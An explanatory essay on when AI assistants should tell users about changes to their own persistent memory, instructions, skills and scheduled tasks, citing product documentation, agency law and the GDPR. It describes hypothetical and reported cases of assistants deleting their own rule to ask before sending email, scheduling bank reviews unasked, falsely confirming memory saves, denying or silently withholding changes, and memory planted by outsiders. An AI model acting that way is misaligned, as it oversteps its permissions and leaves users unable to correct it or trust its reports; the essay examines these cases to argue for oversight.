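# When an AI Assistant Should Tell Its Principal That It Changed Its Own Persistent State

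## What an assistant keeps between sessions, and how it changes

An AI assistant is a language model together with the software that runs it, acting for someone over many sessions. A principal is a party the assistant acts for and answers to: the user, the business that deploys the assistant (the operator), or the assistant's developer. Current assistants take notes on the people they work for, infer what those people want, revise the files that guide their own behaviour, and schedule work for later. These changes affect what the assistant does later, and the person it works for may not see them happen. Builders therefore have to decide which changes an assistant should report to its principal, which need the principal's agreement first, and which it can make without telling anyone.

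Assistants need storage because language models don't retain past conversations on their own. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. Within a session, the model works from its context window, the text it can take in at once, which includes instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. The next session starts without that text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its documentation for Claude Code, a programming assistant, that each session "begins with a fresh context window". To carry information between sessions, software saves text somewhere durable and puts it back into the context later. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps. Its *Memory overview* says that the model remembers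 only what it has saved to disk and that "there is no hidden state".

Persistent state is whatever the assistant stores that outlasts a session and can change its later behaviour. A write is any addition, edit or deletion in that state. Stored text affects the assistant only when it is loaded into the context, and products differ in how much they load. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and leaves the detailed notes for the model to open if it needs them. OpenClaw loads a user profile and a long-term memory file at the start of a session. When the user begins afresh, it also loads the dated notes from today and yesterday.

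### One write and its later effect

A user might tell an assistant twice in one afternoon that its answers are too long. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents one common way for the assistant to keep that feedback for a conversation the following week.

The model first has to judge the remark worth keeping. Anthropic's interface encourages this by automatically inserting an instruction to record status, progress and thoughts as the work goes on, and to assume that the context could vanish at any moment. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a command (here `create`), a path such as `/memories/preferences.txt`, and the text to store. The operator's application checks that the path lies inside the permitted directory, saves the text in a file or a database, and returns a confirmation. A week after the session ends, the user asks about something unrelated. The same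 inserted instruction requires the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else, so it requests a listing, finds the preferences file and requests its contents. The line about short replies is now in the context, and the model gives a shorter answer.

The model, in Anthropic's phrase, "only requests" memory operations. The product layer, the software around the model that stores files, runs tools and draws the interface, carries them out. An operation may therefore not do what the model expects. According to the tool's description, `create` makes a file or overwrites an existing one, but Anthropic's reference behaviour is to return an error if the file already exists, and operators may choose either. The application's builders can also choose the wording it returns, which the model takes as the outcome. An assistant that tells a user "I've saved that" is relaying a confirmation,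 which it can check only by asking the same application to read the file back. The product layer handles every request and could log each one regardless of what the model later tells the user.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give a compact notation for the process. Let *M* be the contents of the store and *U* the user's input in the present session, which includes both the question and any attached material. Let *W* be the mechanism that decides what to write. After the session the store is

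*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

In other words, the new memory is the old memory plus whatever the writer adds, given the input and what the store already held. In a later session the user supplies a new input *U′*. A retrieval mechanism *R* picks out the stored items that seem relevant, the model *G* generates a reply, and the result is

*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*))

The first equation is slightly too simple for real products, because a union can only grow, while Anthropic's tool also lets the model replace text, rename files and delete whole directories. The equation does include attached material in *U*, so web pages and documents can shape memory, as the user's own words can. Outsiders can also plant false memories this way. The second equation shows that a stored item affects a reply only when *R* selects it, so an item that *R* selects every time affects every reply.

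In this notation, the effect of a write can also be measured by comparing *y* with the reply the model would have given from the old store. OpenAI's *Dreaming* contains several such pairs for ChatGPT. In one, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT proposes the skyline, the old neighbourhoods and dinner at a busy food hall. With memory, it answers the same question with a plan built around wildlife photography and breaks in air-conditioned places, and it picks restaurants that take reservations because the user "dislikes" cramped solo seating. The question mentioned none of these preferences. In another pair, a user who has already gone home to California asks for take-out that is still open, and ChatGPT lists all-night restaurants in Singapore because it relies on a memory that was true when the system wrote it but is now out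 of date.

### Writes by the model and writes behind it

In the walk-through above, the model in the conversation saved the information itself. Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish this design from one in which the model only answers the user, and a separate memory manager reads the exchange and selects what to keep. Mem0, a widely used memory system, works this way.

OpenAI has moved from writing memory during conversations towards composing it in the background, while Anthropic has moved the other way. ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, wrote only during the conversation and relied on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that composes memory from past chats. In June 2026 it began to release a new memory system built on that process. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s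 chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's older memory summarised a user's chats every 24 hours, and a small number of organisations still have that version. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude would instead add topics to memory as the user chats. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation starts with the new date without anyone having to ask.

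OpenClaw saves memories in three ways. The model can save notes while it works. When a conversation grows so long that the software must summarise it, OpenClaw first runs a silent turn in which the model saves anything important. That turn uses a private copy of the conversation, so the notes remain but the continuing conversation has no record of the model saving them. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes the third way, a nightly process that is on by default and set for 3 a.m. It scores candidate notes, giving the greatest weight to relevance and how often a note has come up, and promotes those that pass fixed thresholds into long-term memory. It can also merge or replace existing entries, but OpenClaw rejects any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of them and keeps a copy of the previous version. The process writes counts and highlights of the changes to a diary file for people to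 read, but it sends no chat message.

A model that talks to the user at 9 a.m. has no record in its context of what a background process did at 3 a.m. If the user asks whether anything in its memory has changed, it could answer "no" in good faith and be wrong, unless the software has given it a diary or other log of the changes. Training a model to disclose its own writes therefore covers only the writes it makes itself. For the rest, the product layer has to tell the user or give the model the information to do so. Claude Code's interface already does some of this by printing lines such as "Saved 2 memories" while the model works.

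### The kinds of persistent state

An assistant keeps more between sessions than the word "memory" suggests. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, uses a broader notion that includes open tasks, permissions, credentials and the conditions under which an assistant will act unprompted. The survey sorts stored items partly by what they can do once the assistant retrieves them. In roughly increasing order of stakes, a fact is evidence for the model to weigh, a preference is an instruction it applies, and a skill is an action it can call.

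Saved facts are the most familiar kind of persistent state. Claude Code's notes include the user's role and expertise, a project's decisions and deadlines, and where to find outside information. Both the model and background processes save facts, and the problem is usually that the facts go out of date, as with the traveller who had left Singapore.

A learned preference is a stored conclusion about what the user wants, which the assistant has inferred and the user has not stated. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a machine-learning researcher opened the profile that an OpenClaw assistant had been keeping and found a "Strategic decision filter" in it. The researcher thought it accurate, but had never told the assistant any such thing. Background processes write preferences too, and the form in which a system stores them can hide where they came from. OpenClaw's guidance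 is to put stable preferences in the profile as commands, without dates, and to replace them in place when they change. An observation that the user twice complained about length thus becomes "keep replies short". In a later session the model reads what looks like an order from the user, and has no way to tell from that line that it was a guess. (OpenClaw does advise keeping the dated history in the daily notes, where someone could look it up.)

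Standing instructions are stored text that the assistant reads at the start of a session and treats as guidance on how to behave. In Claude Code, the user normally writes them, and the model adds to them on request. OpenClaw gives the assistant more freedom to change them. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, runs several OpenClaw assistants, and its *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw* reports that the assistant can edit the file for its identity and values, its operating manual with safety rules, and its memory files. Standing instructions guide the model but don't guarantee what it will do. Anthropic advises users who want to block an action outright to use a hook, which is code that the product layer runs whatever the model decides.

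Skills are stored procedures. When Bau Lab's assistants needed email, they installed the software, configured it, and wrote up the steps so that they could repeat them after a restart. The assistant in the Hugging Face account built its own tool for transcribing voice messages and set itself to use it from then on. Ding and colleagues regard a bad skill as far more dangerous than a bad fact, because using a skill means taking action. They also point out that most systems do not enforce the difference, and that skills, facts and records of events are often the same sort of text entry with different labels.

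Scheduled tasks are stored work that the assistant will start later without a new request. OpenClaw wakes its assistants at regular intervals (about every half hour in Bau Lab's set-up) to check email or do maintenance, and it runs other jobs at set times. Some of OpenClaw's own software also creates scheduled tasks, such as the memory component, which sets up the nightly job described above. But scheduled tasks, new skills and edits to instructions usually come from the user or from the model in a session. That session can take place without a person. Bau Lab's assistants once repaired their email connection and updated their configuration at 3 a.m. without being asked.

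Model weights differ from the other kinds of persistent state because the developer changes them, not the assistant during its work. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on, but by default it does not train on content from business and education workspaces. Such training can change how a model behaves towards everyone, and it leaves no entry that a user could look up and delete. Since the assistant has no change of its own to report here, what follows covers only the other five kinds.

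### Why a write is unlike an ordinary action

A write that changes how an assistant handles email may affect every message for a year, and unlike a single sent email, it has no recipient. Ding and colleagues give several examples. A stored preference can fill in the details of a later request without anyone choosing them again. A stored credential can keep granting access after the user meant it to expire. An old summary can outweigh fresh evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher. In each case the later action may look reasonable on its own, and someone would have to trace that action to a record from another session to find the fault.

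It is often hard to trace what an assistant has remembered and how that affects its answers. ChatGPT can show the sources behind a personalised answer, but OpenAI cautions that the list may leave out some factors and that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may omit details. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat that produced it.

Many writes are trivial, and one that the assistant never reads again has no effect. A user can correct or delete a stored note, unlike a sent email, but only after finding it, and correcting it does not undo what the assistant did in the meantime. Ding and colleagues found some mechanism for rolling back state in only 27 of the 435 works they coded.

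### Four example changes

The differences between kinds of write are easier to judge on particular cases. Four will recur:

- **(a) Short replies.** After two complaints about length, the assistant notes that the user likes short replies. This is a learned preference, close to what the user said, and the user will see its effect in every answer.
- **(b) The hiking question.** A user asks for flat trails with plenty of places to sit down, and the assistant stores that the user has a heart condition. The user asked about hiking and disclosed no diagnosis. The conclusion may be false, and it could surface months later in advice about insurance or travel. Claude does not store health topics by default, though a user can switch them on.
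- **(c) Email without asking.** The assistant edits its own instructions so that it no longer asks before sending email. How much this changes depends on where the old rule lived. If it was only a line of text, the edit removes it. If the product layer also holds each message until the user approves it, that check still stands.
- **(d) The monthly bank review.** While helping with a budget, the assistant schedules a review of the user's bank account on the first of every month. Each review opens private financial records, perhaps long after the user has forgotten the conversation. Anthropic never lets Claude save financial account numbers to memory, and has designed it to save nothing from chats that use linked bank accounts. Such limits govern memory, and a schedule can sit elsewhere: OpenClaw, for one, keeps scheduled tasks apart from its memory files. In a product that did both, a user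 could read through every saved memory and find no sign that the review existed.

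## Approval, notice, record and silence

A builder can treat a write such as the monthly bank review in four ways, which differ in whether the change waits for the principal's approval and how the principal could learn of it.

- **Prior approval:** the change waits until the principal agrees to it. If the principal never answers, it never takes effect.
- **Notice:** the assistant makes the change, and the model or the product layer actively tells the principal. If the principal does nothing, the change stands.
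- **Record:** the software logs the change where the principal can find it, but alerts nobody.
- **Unrecorded change:** nobody tells the principal, and the principal has no way to look the change up.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, has an experimental feature that requires prior approval. According to Google's *Auto Memory*, a background agent reads past sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten user messages, then drafts memories and skills. The drafts go to an inbox, where the user can read each proposed memory as a diff, a line-by-line view of what would change. No session loads a draft until the user accepts it, and the background agent can't edit the active memory files itself. The approval requirement covers only what the agent infers. When the user tells the assistant to remember something, it can edit the memory file directly. That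 seems right, provided the assistant saves what the user asked for, because the request is already an approval.

An approval also has to apply to a particular change. Hermes Agent, an assistant made by Nous Research, has an optional gate that holds memory writes until the user approves them. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, when a held write would edit or delete an entry, the software keeps a copy of that entry. If the entry changes before the user answers, Hermes rejects the write even if the user approves it. Without that check, a user could approve the removal of one note and lose a different one. The gate is off by default, but edits and deletions by Hermes's background review still need approval, while its additions do not.

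Deletions are also harder to detect from a record. A file of current memories shows lines that were added but not that a line was removed. Claude Code stamps many of its memory files with the time of the last write, so a reader can tell that something changed, but not what the file said before. If the assistant in case (c) deletes the line about asking before it sends email, a user who reads the instructions afterwards will see no sign of the deletion. Unless the software keeps earlier versions or a log, that deletion is an unrecorded change, even though the user can open the file at any time.

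### Consent to memory, settings pages and notices at use

A user who switches memory on permits the assistant to save things in general, but hasn't approved any particular entry, because they haven't seen what it will save. Someone who turns memory on to avoid repeating a dietary restriction hasn't agreed to a note about a heart condition. Where memory is on by default, the user may not have given even that general permission.

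Anthropic already requires specific approval for some risky commands in Claude Code. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. The user can lift some of its blocks by stating approval in the conversation, but must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push", which permits Claude to overwrite the history of a shared code repository, doesn't lift the block because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. A similar test would work for memory, where approval would count if the principal knew enough about the change to have refused it. A narrow standing approval, such as "save my formatting preferences without asking", can pass.

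ChatGPT's memory summary leaves some things out, so it is not a full record of changes. Even a complete settings page informs users only when they decide to look at it. When OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, users already had a page for viewing and deleting memories. That September, feedback from the test led OpenAI to add a "Memory updated" notice with a link to the page, according to an update to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Augment Code's *Agent Memory Review* (2025) describes a similar change to a programming assistant. The assistant had been saving some poor-quality memories, and users could audit them only by opening the memories file from time to time. Augment Code added a button to the summary of each turn that lets the user approve, edit or discard new memories.

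Some products tell the user when the assistant uses a memory, but not when it writes one. Mistral AI's *Make Memory work for you* (2025) explains that the company's chatbot, Le Chat, saves useful information automatically. It promises that Le Chat will show when it is recalling something, where the memory came from and why it is relevant, and compares these displays to "clickable receipts". A notice at use has an advantage over a notice at writing because the user can see what the memory does. A user may not see the effect of the entry "User prefers concise answers" until it shortens an answer in which they wanted detail. A notice at use also spares the user messages about memories that never come up again.

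How well a notice at use works depends on the kind of change. For the short replies in case (a), it would either appear under every answer or soon need to stop. For the hiking question, it might come months after the user asked about trails, in the middle of a conversation about insurance, and only if the software correctly identified the memory as a source. It fails for the email rule because the assistant has removed an instruction and has nothing left to recall. It would also come too late to warn the principal about the bank review, because the assistant has already opened the account by the time the task runs. Notices at use therefore suit facts and preferences, as a supplement to whatever the principal hears when the memory is written. Claude Code shows both kinds of notice, with lines such as "Saved 2 memories" and "Recalled 2 memories".

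### How Claude Code mixes the treatments

How Claude Code handles a change depends on the kind of file, the user's settings and the software version. When the model writes notes for itself, the user sees a notice such as "Saved 2 memories", which gives only the number saved. To see what changed, the user can type `/memory` to read the notes as plain text, edit or delete them, or switch the note-taking feature off. The feature is on by default in local sessions and off by default in most sessions on an organisation's own servers.

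Standing instructions are stored mainly in files named CLAUDE.md. When a user runs `/init`, Claude studies the project and writes a first version of the file. If the file already exists, Claude suggests improvements instead of overwriting it. A newer form of the command asks questions and presents a proposal before writing any files, but users must first set an environment variable to get it. Another command checks existing instructions for outdated or contradictory content and proposes edits, but changes nothing until the user asks Claude to apply them.

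A CLAUDE.md file can import text from other files into the context. The first time a project's instructions import something from outside the working directory, Claude Code lists the files and asks for approval. If the user declines, the imports stay off and Claude Code doesn't ask again. Anthropic requires approval because other people may have put those files into a shared project. It generally trusts imports in the user's personal instruction file, since the user wrote it. The dialog appears once per project and lists files, so a user who agrees is approving a source, not the text that someone might add to it later.

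What Claude can do without asking also depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most file edits. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* defends this change partly on the ground that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In auto mode, Claude can edit files inside the working directory without a prompt, except on protected paths, where the classifier decides. Settings files are protected, but the model's own memory notes are exempt, and Anthropic's list of protected paths doesn't name a CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder. By those rules, Claude could rewrite a project's standing instructions without asking the user, though a team that keeps the file under version control would have a record.

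A classifier's verdict may be a useful safety check, but it isn't prior approval, because the principal hasn't agreed to anything. This matters for mods, which are add-on code that Claude can write and Claude Code then runs. On 4 November 2026, Anthropic added a record of the user's answer when Claude Code asks whether to turn on mods that Claude has written. In a release five days later, Claude Code turns on such mods without asking when it is in auto mode. Any description of how Claude Code treats a change therefore has to give the mode and the version.

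### Model-made and product-made notices

The model can report a change in its reply, or the product layer can detect the change and display a message. The model can explain the change better because it has the conversation in its context. For example, it can tell the user that it guessed at a heart condition from a question about flat trails. But it may have no record of background writes, and it can also report a write that never took place, saying "I've added that to my memory" without calling the memory tool. In its advice to users, Nous Research says this explains the large majority of cases in which an assistant promises to remember something and then forgets it. Small models, with fewer than about 30 billion parameters, often report writes they did not make.

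Software can check for changes without relying on the model's account. In *fix*, rly09 (2026), a contributor to a web interface for Hermes, proposed that before and after each turn the interface record the size and last-modified time of the two memory files, the file that defines the assistant's identity, and every skill file. If memory or a skill has changed, the browser briefly displays a message. The project released the feature three days after the proposal, in June 2026.

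During review, another member of the project found a bug that shows how such a notice can fail. To avoid announcing the same save twice, the code labeled each announcement and suppressed any whose label had already been used. But every memory save in a session got the same label, so a user would have seen a message for the first save and nothing for later ones, though the files had changed each time. This is arguably worse than having no notices, since a user who has seen one message will take later silence to mean that nothing changed. The reviewer recommended adding the turn to the label.

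File comparison has limits even when the code works. It covers only the files on its list, so it would miss a new scheduled task or a memory held by an outside service. It shows that a file changed, but not why, and it can't distinguish the assistant's edit from one the user made in another window during the same turn. It can also miss changes made between turns. Hermes's background review runs after a turn. If it saves something after the second measurement and before the next turn begins, the next measurement already includes the change, so neither turn's comparison shows it.

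Hermes itself builds its notices from the results of memory and skill operations. Its message about a batch of skill changes names only the operations that the software applied, leaving out writes that are awaiting approval or that it rolled back. This avoids false claims such as "I've added that", and it also works for the background review. It could still miss a change made to the same file in another way, such as by a command the model runs in a terminal.

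The two sources of notices fail in different ways, so a builder has good reason to combine them. The product layer should report what changed, based on the operations it carried out and checked against a comparison of files. The model can add why it made the change. The user can then compare the explanation with the change, and the builder can measure how often the model's reports are accurate.

### Which principal to tell

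When an assistant has a single user on a personal machine, it is obvious who should approve a change or be told about it. This is harder to determine in a business or team, because the person in the conversation may not have the authority to approve the change, or may not be the only one whose later sessions it will affect.

An assistant should normally disclose personal memories only to the user. If a company's assistant infers that an employee has a heart condition, notifying the employer would be a serious breach of privacy. In ChatGPT, OpenAI separates control of the memory feature from access to the memories. Owners of an enterprise account can turn memory off for everyone. People who build custom versions of ChatGPT can choose whether to give them memory, but in the design that OpenAI announced in 2024, the builders don't see what those versions remember about users. OpenAI may also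 keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. These logs may help an investigation, but users can't access them, so they don't serve as a record for the user.

Changes to an operator's rules need the operator's agreement, and the user at the keyboard may have no authority to give it. Organisations can send settings for Claude Code to their employees' machines. Since late October 2026, Claude's file tools have needed confirmation from whoever is using the machine before editing the local copy of those settings. The organisation's protection comes instead from a separate change that Anthropic made a day later, which makes Claude Code refuse a stored copy that fails verification. In a product without such a check, the assistant would have to refuse the edit or send the request to an administrator.

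When memory is shared, one person's session can change how the assistant behaves towards others. Teams usually share a project's CLAUDE.md through version control, so an edit made during one programmer's session can reach every colleague's assistant. A notice in that programmer's window doesn't reach the colleagues. Version control gives them a record of the edit, and if changes are reviewed before they are accepted, the team can also approve the edit beforehand. Google is more cautious with inferred memories. Its Auto Memory can propose changes to a user's private and personal memory, but not to the instruction file that a project's members share.

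Nous Research warns against letting two running copies of Hermes write to the same memory. Each loads what the other saved and builds on it, until the store contains material that neither the copies nor the user wrote. A notice can then identify the latest edit but not the true source of its content. If several people or assistants must share a store, each entry should record its author and source from the start, and inferred changes are better left as proposals. Nous Research similarly advises anyone adding tools to the background review to prefer those that submit proposals to a person.

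### What a useful notice contains

A principal who receives a notice needs to know what changed, why, what effect it will have and how to undo it. Current notices cover at most part of this. "Saved 2 memories" leaves out all four, as does Hermes's default line. Hermes's verbose setting previews the content, for example "User prefers terse replies", and shows old and new text for an edited skill. Users can also turn the line off, but the review still writes changes, and they then have to check a timeline of what Hermes has learned. ChatGPT's "Memory updated" led directly to a page where the user could delete the entry.

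A preference for short replies needs only a one-line notice: "Saved: you prefer short replies, because you asked twice today. This applies to new chats. Undo." The heart condition needs more care because the assistant must present it as a guess. It should tell the user that it inferred a possible heart condition from a request for flat trails with seating, and that this could affect later answers about health, travel or insurance. The inference looks weak when stated this way. If a builder would be embarrassed to show the notice, the assistant probably shouldn't save the memory.

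The notice about email should quote the old rule beside the new one, because "Updated my instructions" would be true but nearly useless. It should also make clear whether the product layer still holds each message for approval. If the assistant sends a notice about the bank review, the user needs to know which account the assistant will open, the date of the first run, whether the task ever ends and where to cancel it.

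An "undo" button also has to do what the user expects. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant refer to something less often, but it doesn't delete the source. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory fully to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to clear that information from any files or connected apps. If a button deletes only the stored note, a background process that reads old chats could draw the same conclusion again. The notice should offer to exclude the source as well, or warn the user that the memory may return.

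## Why a principal should be told

Every notice takes some of the user's attention, even a clear one with a working undo button, so a builder needs a reason to send one. The arguments for telling the principal rest on the law about acting for other people, the need to correct mistakes, honesty, and people's rights over information about themselves. Some of these arguments fall far short of showing that a notice is needed.

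### An agent's duty to inform

In common-law countries, the law of agency governs relationships in which one person acts for another, as an estate agent does for a seller or a broker does for an investor. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is the standard summary of the American rules. Courts give it weight, though it isn't legislation. Under its definition, an agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control.

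Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a "reasonable effort" to tell the principal facts that the agent knows, or ought to know, if the agent has reason to know that the principal would want them or if they are "material to the agent's duties to the principal". The principal can waive this duty by making clear that they don't want a certain kind of information. The duty also doesn't apply where telling the principal would breach a superior duty to someone else, such as a duty to keep another client's confidence.

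Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement as its Reporter, explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that this duty helps the principal exercise control and covers the agent's own material actions and omissions. Section 2020 of the California Civil Code is more direct and requires an agent to use "ordinary diligence" to keep the principal informed of what the agent does in that role.

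The duty matters a great deal when an agent alters something the principal has already approved. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (2016), the Delaware Court of Chancery examined the hiring of a second-in-command by Yahoo's chief executive. A board committee approved an offer letter and reserved the power to approve any material change. The chief executive then changed the terms in ways that raised the new executive's potential pay, apparently without telling the committee. The court cited section 8.11 and found grounds for an investigation, but it did not find that anyone had breached a duty. The email edit in case (c) is similar, because the user agreed to an assistant that asks before sending and now has one that sends without asking.

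An assistant acts on its principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Anyone in that position must tell the principal material facts, including facts about their own conduct. A write that changes how the assistant will do later work can be a material fact, and when it is, the assistant should tell the principal.

The premise about "anyone in that position" is the argument's weak point, because the law applies it to people and organisations. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law only as a way of analysing AI systems, and notes that, under the Restatement, computer programs are not legal agents "at present" but instruments of the people who use them. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) adds that the law controls human agents partly through financial and criminal penalties, which software can't suffer.

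These are good reasons not to claim that an assistant has a legal duty under section 8.11. But the duty exists because a principal can't control what they don't know about, and that is true of a standing instruction the user has never seen, whether a person or a program wrote it. The company that builds the product can bear the responsibility instead, since it decides what the software reports and a court can hold it liable.

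In one respect, an assistant's user may need to be told about such changes more than a human agent's employer does. Riedl and Desai imagine an assistant that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and chooses the more expensive offer because the company behind the assistant has a deal with the seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. If the assistant also stored "prefers this seller" in its memory file, the same bias would affect later purchases, and anyone reading the file would think the preference was the user's own.

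Kolt also notes that it is unclear how to establish what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". This is hard for facts stored in a model's weights but much easier for writes, because the product layer carries them out and can log them. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of software agents that bargain for people, already turns other agency duties (loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candour and diligence) into events that a program can check. Its candour measure checks for false statements, such as misreporting an offer to the principal. An agent that volunteered nothing might do well on it, so a test of the duty to inform would need to count omissions too.

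An AI assistant doesn't need to report trivial changes to its persistent state, but it should report serious ones. Human assistants don't announce everything they learn either. A good secretary who notices that the boss dislikes early meetings stops booking them, and a memo about it would be absurd. The law allows this, since it requires disclosure only of facts that are material or that the principal would want to know. But the boss would expect the same secretary to speak up before sending letters in the boss's name without asking, or before looking through the boss's bank statements every month.

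The comparison with a secretary also has limits. Most people have a fair idea of what a colleague will notice and remember, but users have little experience of what an assistant will think worth keeping. A colleague's memory also fades, and agency law allows for this. Courts often treat a principal as knowing what the agent knows, but DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, points out that they make an exception for facts the agent has since forgotten. A stored note, by contrast, can stay word for word until someone changes it.

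### Mistakes that nobody knows to correct

Telling the user about a stored entry makes mistakes easier to correct. Assistants sometimes store things that are false, out of date or badly worded, and the software can load the same mistake into many later sessions. Someone can fix it deliberately only if they know the entry exists, or suspect it does and have somewhere to look. The user is often the only person who can tell that the entry is wrong. For example, the assistant can't know whether a person asking about flat trails has a heart condition. So the user should be able to find the entry, and the assistant should tell them about it if they would otherwise be unlikely to look.

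*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for human oversight of Anthropic's models. It says that training is imperfect and could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views, so people must be able to find and correct such problems "before they proliferate". This argument is about the model itself, so it applies only weakly to a note about short replies. It applies better to standing instructions, because an assistant that rewrites the text guiding its behaviour can lastingly change its conduct without any change to its weights, and a developer who tested only the model would miss this.

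The objection that the user will notice the behaviour anyway is mostly right for case (a), where the user can see that answers have suddenly become shorter and ask for longer ones. Even there, the user may attribute the change to a new version of the model, and asking for a longer answer may fix only that answer while the stored preference keeps shortening the rest.

A rough calculation helps show when it is enough to rely on the user to notice a wrong entry. Suppose that each time the entry affects an answer, there is a probability *d* that the user notices, traces the fault to the entry and fixes it. On average, the entry will affect 1/*d* answers before the user fixes it. Now suppose that telling the user at the time of the write leads them to fix the entry immediately with probability *n*. The average falls to (1 − *n*)/*d*, so telling the user prevents an average of *n*/*d* bad answers.

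Suppose *n* is one half. For a preference about length, *d* might also be one half, and the notice prevents one bad answer. For a guess about health that affects recommendations without being mentioned, *d* might be one in fifty, and the notice prevents 25. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that every affected answer is equally easy to catch. But with other values too, a notice is most useful when the change is hardest to detect from the assistant's behaviour.

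Some of the example changes are hard for the user to detect. If the assistant leaves a mountain trek out of its holiday suggestions because it has stored a note about a heart condition, the user sees a reasonable list and has no reason to ask what is missing. The bank review might run for months without producing anything the user sees. The user may well notice the email edit, but only after a message has gone out. Counting bad answers understates that harm, because one email to the wrong person can be worse than fifty answers of the wrong length.

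### Silence, denial and false confirmation

An assistant can fail to mention a change, deny it when the user asks, or claim to have saved something it didn't. Denials and false confirmations are easier to condemn than silence, because both are false statements.

An assistant shouldn't assert something it has good reason to think is false, or present something as done when it has no evidence that it happened. A model whose context shows that it edited its instructions shouldn't say "I haven't changed my instructions", and a model that never called the memory tool shouldn't say "I've added that to my memory". This applies even to minor changes. An assistant may have no duty to announce that it noted a preference for short replies, but it still shouldn't deny having done so.

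False confirmations can also cause harm that silence would not. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy and the assistant replies that it has made a note when it hasn't. The user then has a reason not to repeat the allergy when asking it to order dinner the next week. Had the assistant said nothing, the user might have mentioned it again. An assistant should therefore confirm a save only after the product layer has reported success, and should tell the user if the save failed or is still waiting for approval.

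Silence is harder to judge. Anthropic allows Claude to keep the contents of a system prompt (the instructions an operator gives the model before the user's first message) confidential if the operator wants that, but Claude may not deny that the prompt exists. The user then knows that the assistant is holding something back and can decide how far to trust it. The same rule works for stored state. If an operator has a legitimate reason to keep a standing instruction private, the assistant can say that it has stored instructions it can't share.

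The parallel is weaker for memories about the user. An operator writes its own system prompt and may have commercial reasons to protect it. Those reasons don't apply to a note about the user's health, and it's hard to think of a good reason to withhold it from that user.

Silence can mislead when a user who is used to announcements takes a missing one to mean that nothing changed. A partial report can also mislead: "I've noted that you like short replies" is true, but it gives a false picture if the assistant also recorded a possible heart condition in the same turn. It would be worse still for an assistant to keep quiet because the user was likely to object. This is plausible, since Kolt notes that AI systems can already deceive people, including by strategically withholding information.

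For ordinary writes, honesty largely requires the assistant to answer truthfully when asked, not to send notices. But to say what changed, the assistant needs a way to find out. A model that can't see what a background process did overnight should say that it has changed nothing in this conversation, then check the log before saying more. Without a log, it can only say that it doesn't know. Honesty therefore supports recording every change, including those too small to announce.

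### Consent and personal data

The privacy argument is that a stored inference about someone is information about that person, and people are entitled to know what information an organisation keeps about them and why. One reason is that they can't have it corrected or deleted unless they know about it. A company that stores inferences about its users is therefore obliged to tell them what it keeps.

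The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes much of this a legal requirement. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice held in the *Nowak* case (2017) that this can include opinions and assessments. A note guessing that a user has a heart condition can therefore be personal data, even if the guess is wrong. The GDPR places the duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data, not on the assistant. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home for purely personal purposes is exempt, though a company that supplies the model may still have duties.

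Article 5 requires the controller to process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and for specified purposes. The controller must hold no more data than those purposes require, keep it accurate and secure, and not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. It must also be able to show that it complies, which is difficult if its software makes unrecorded changes.

Articles 13 and 14 cover what the controller must tell people without being asked. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from the person concerned must explain at that time who it is, its purposes and legal basis, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data or how it decides that, and what rights the person has. Article 14 applies when the data comes from elsewhere. The controller must then add the categories of data and their source, and provide all the information within a reasonable period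 of at most a month. The deadline is earlier if it uses the data to contact the person or discloses it to someone else first. Both articles make an exception where the person already has the information, and Article 14 has several more.

Neither article specifies which of them covers an inference, which draws on the user's words but adds something the user never supplied. Under either one, a company can generally meet its duty with a clear privacy notice that describes the kinds of inference it stores and what it does with them. Neither requires a message every time the assistant saves a memory.

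Article 15 requires a controller to confirm, when asked, whether it is processing data about a person. If it is, it must provide a copy of the data and state the purposes of the processing, the categories of data, the recipients, the expected storage period and, if it didn't collect the data from that person, any available information about the source. It normally has a month to respond. A company can hardly do this for memories that its own systems can't list, so Article 15 is a strong reason to keep a readable record of memories and where they came from.

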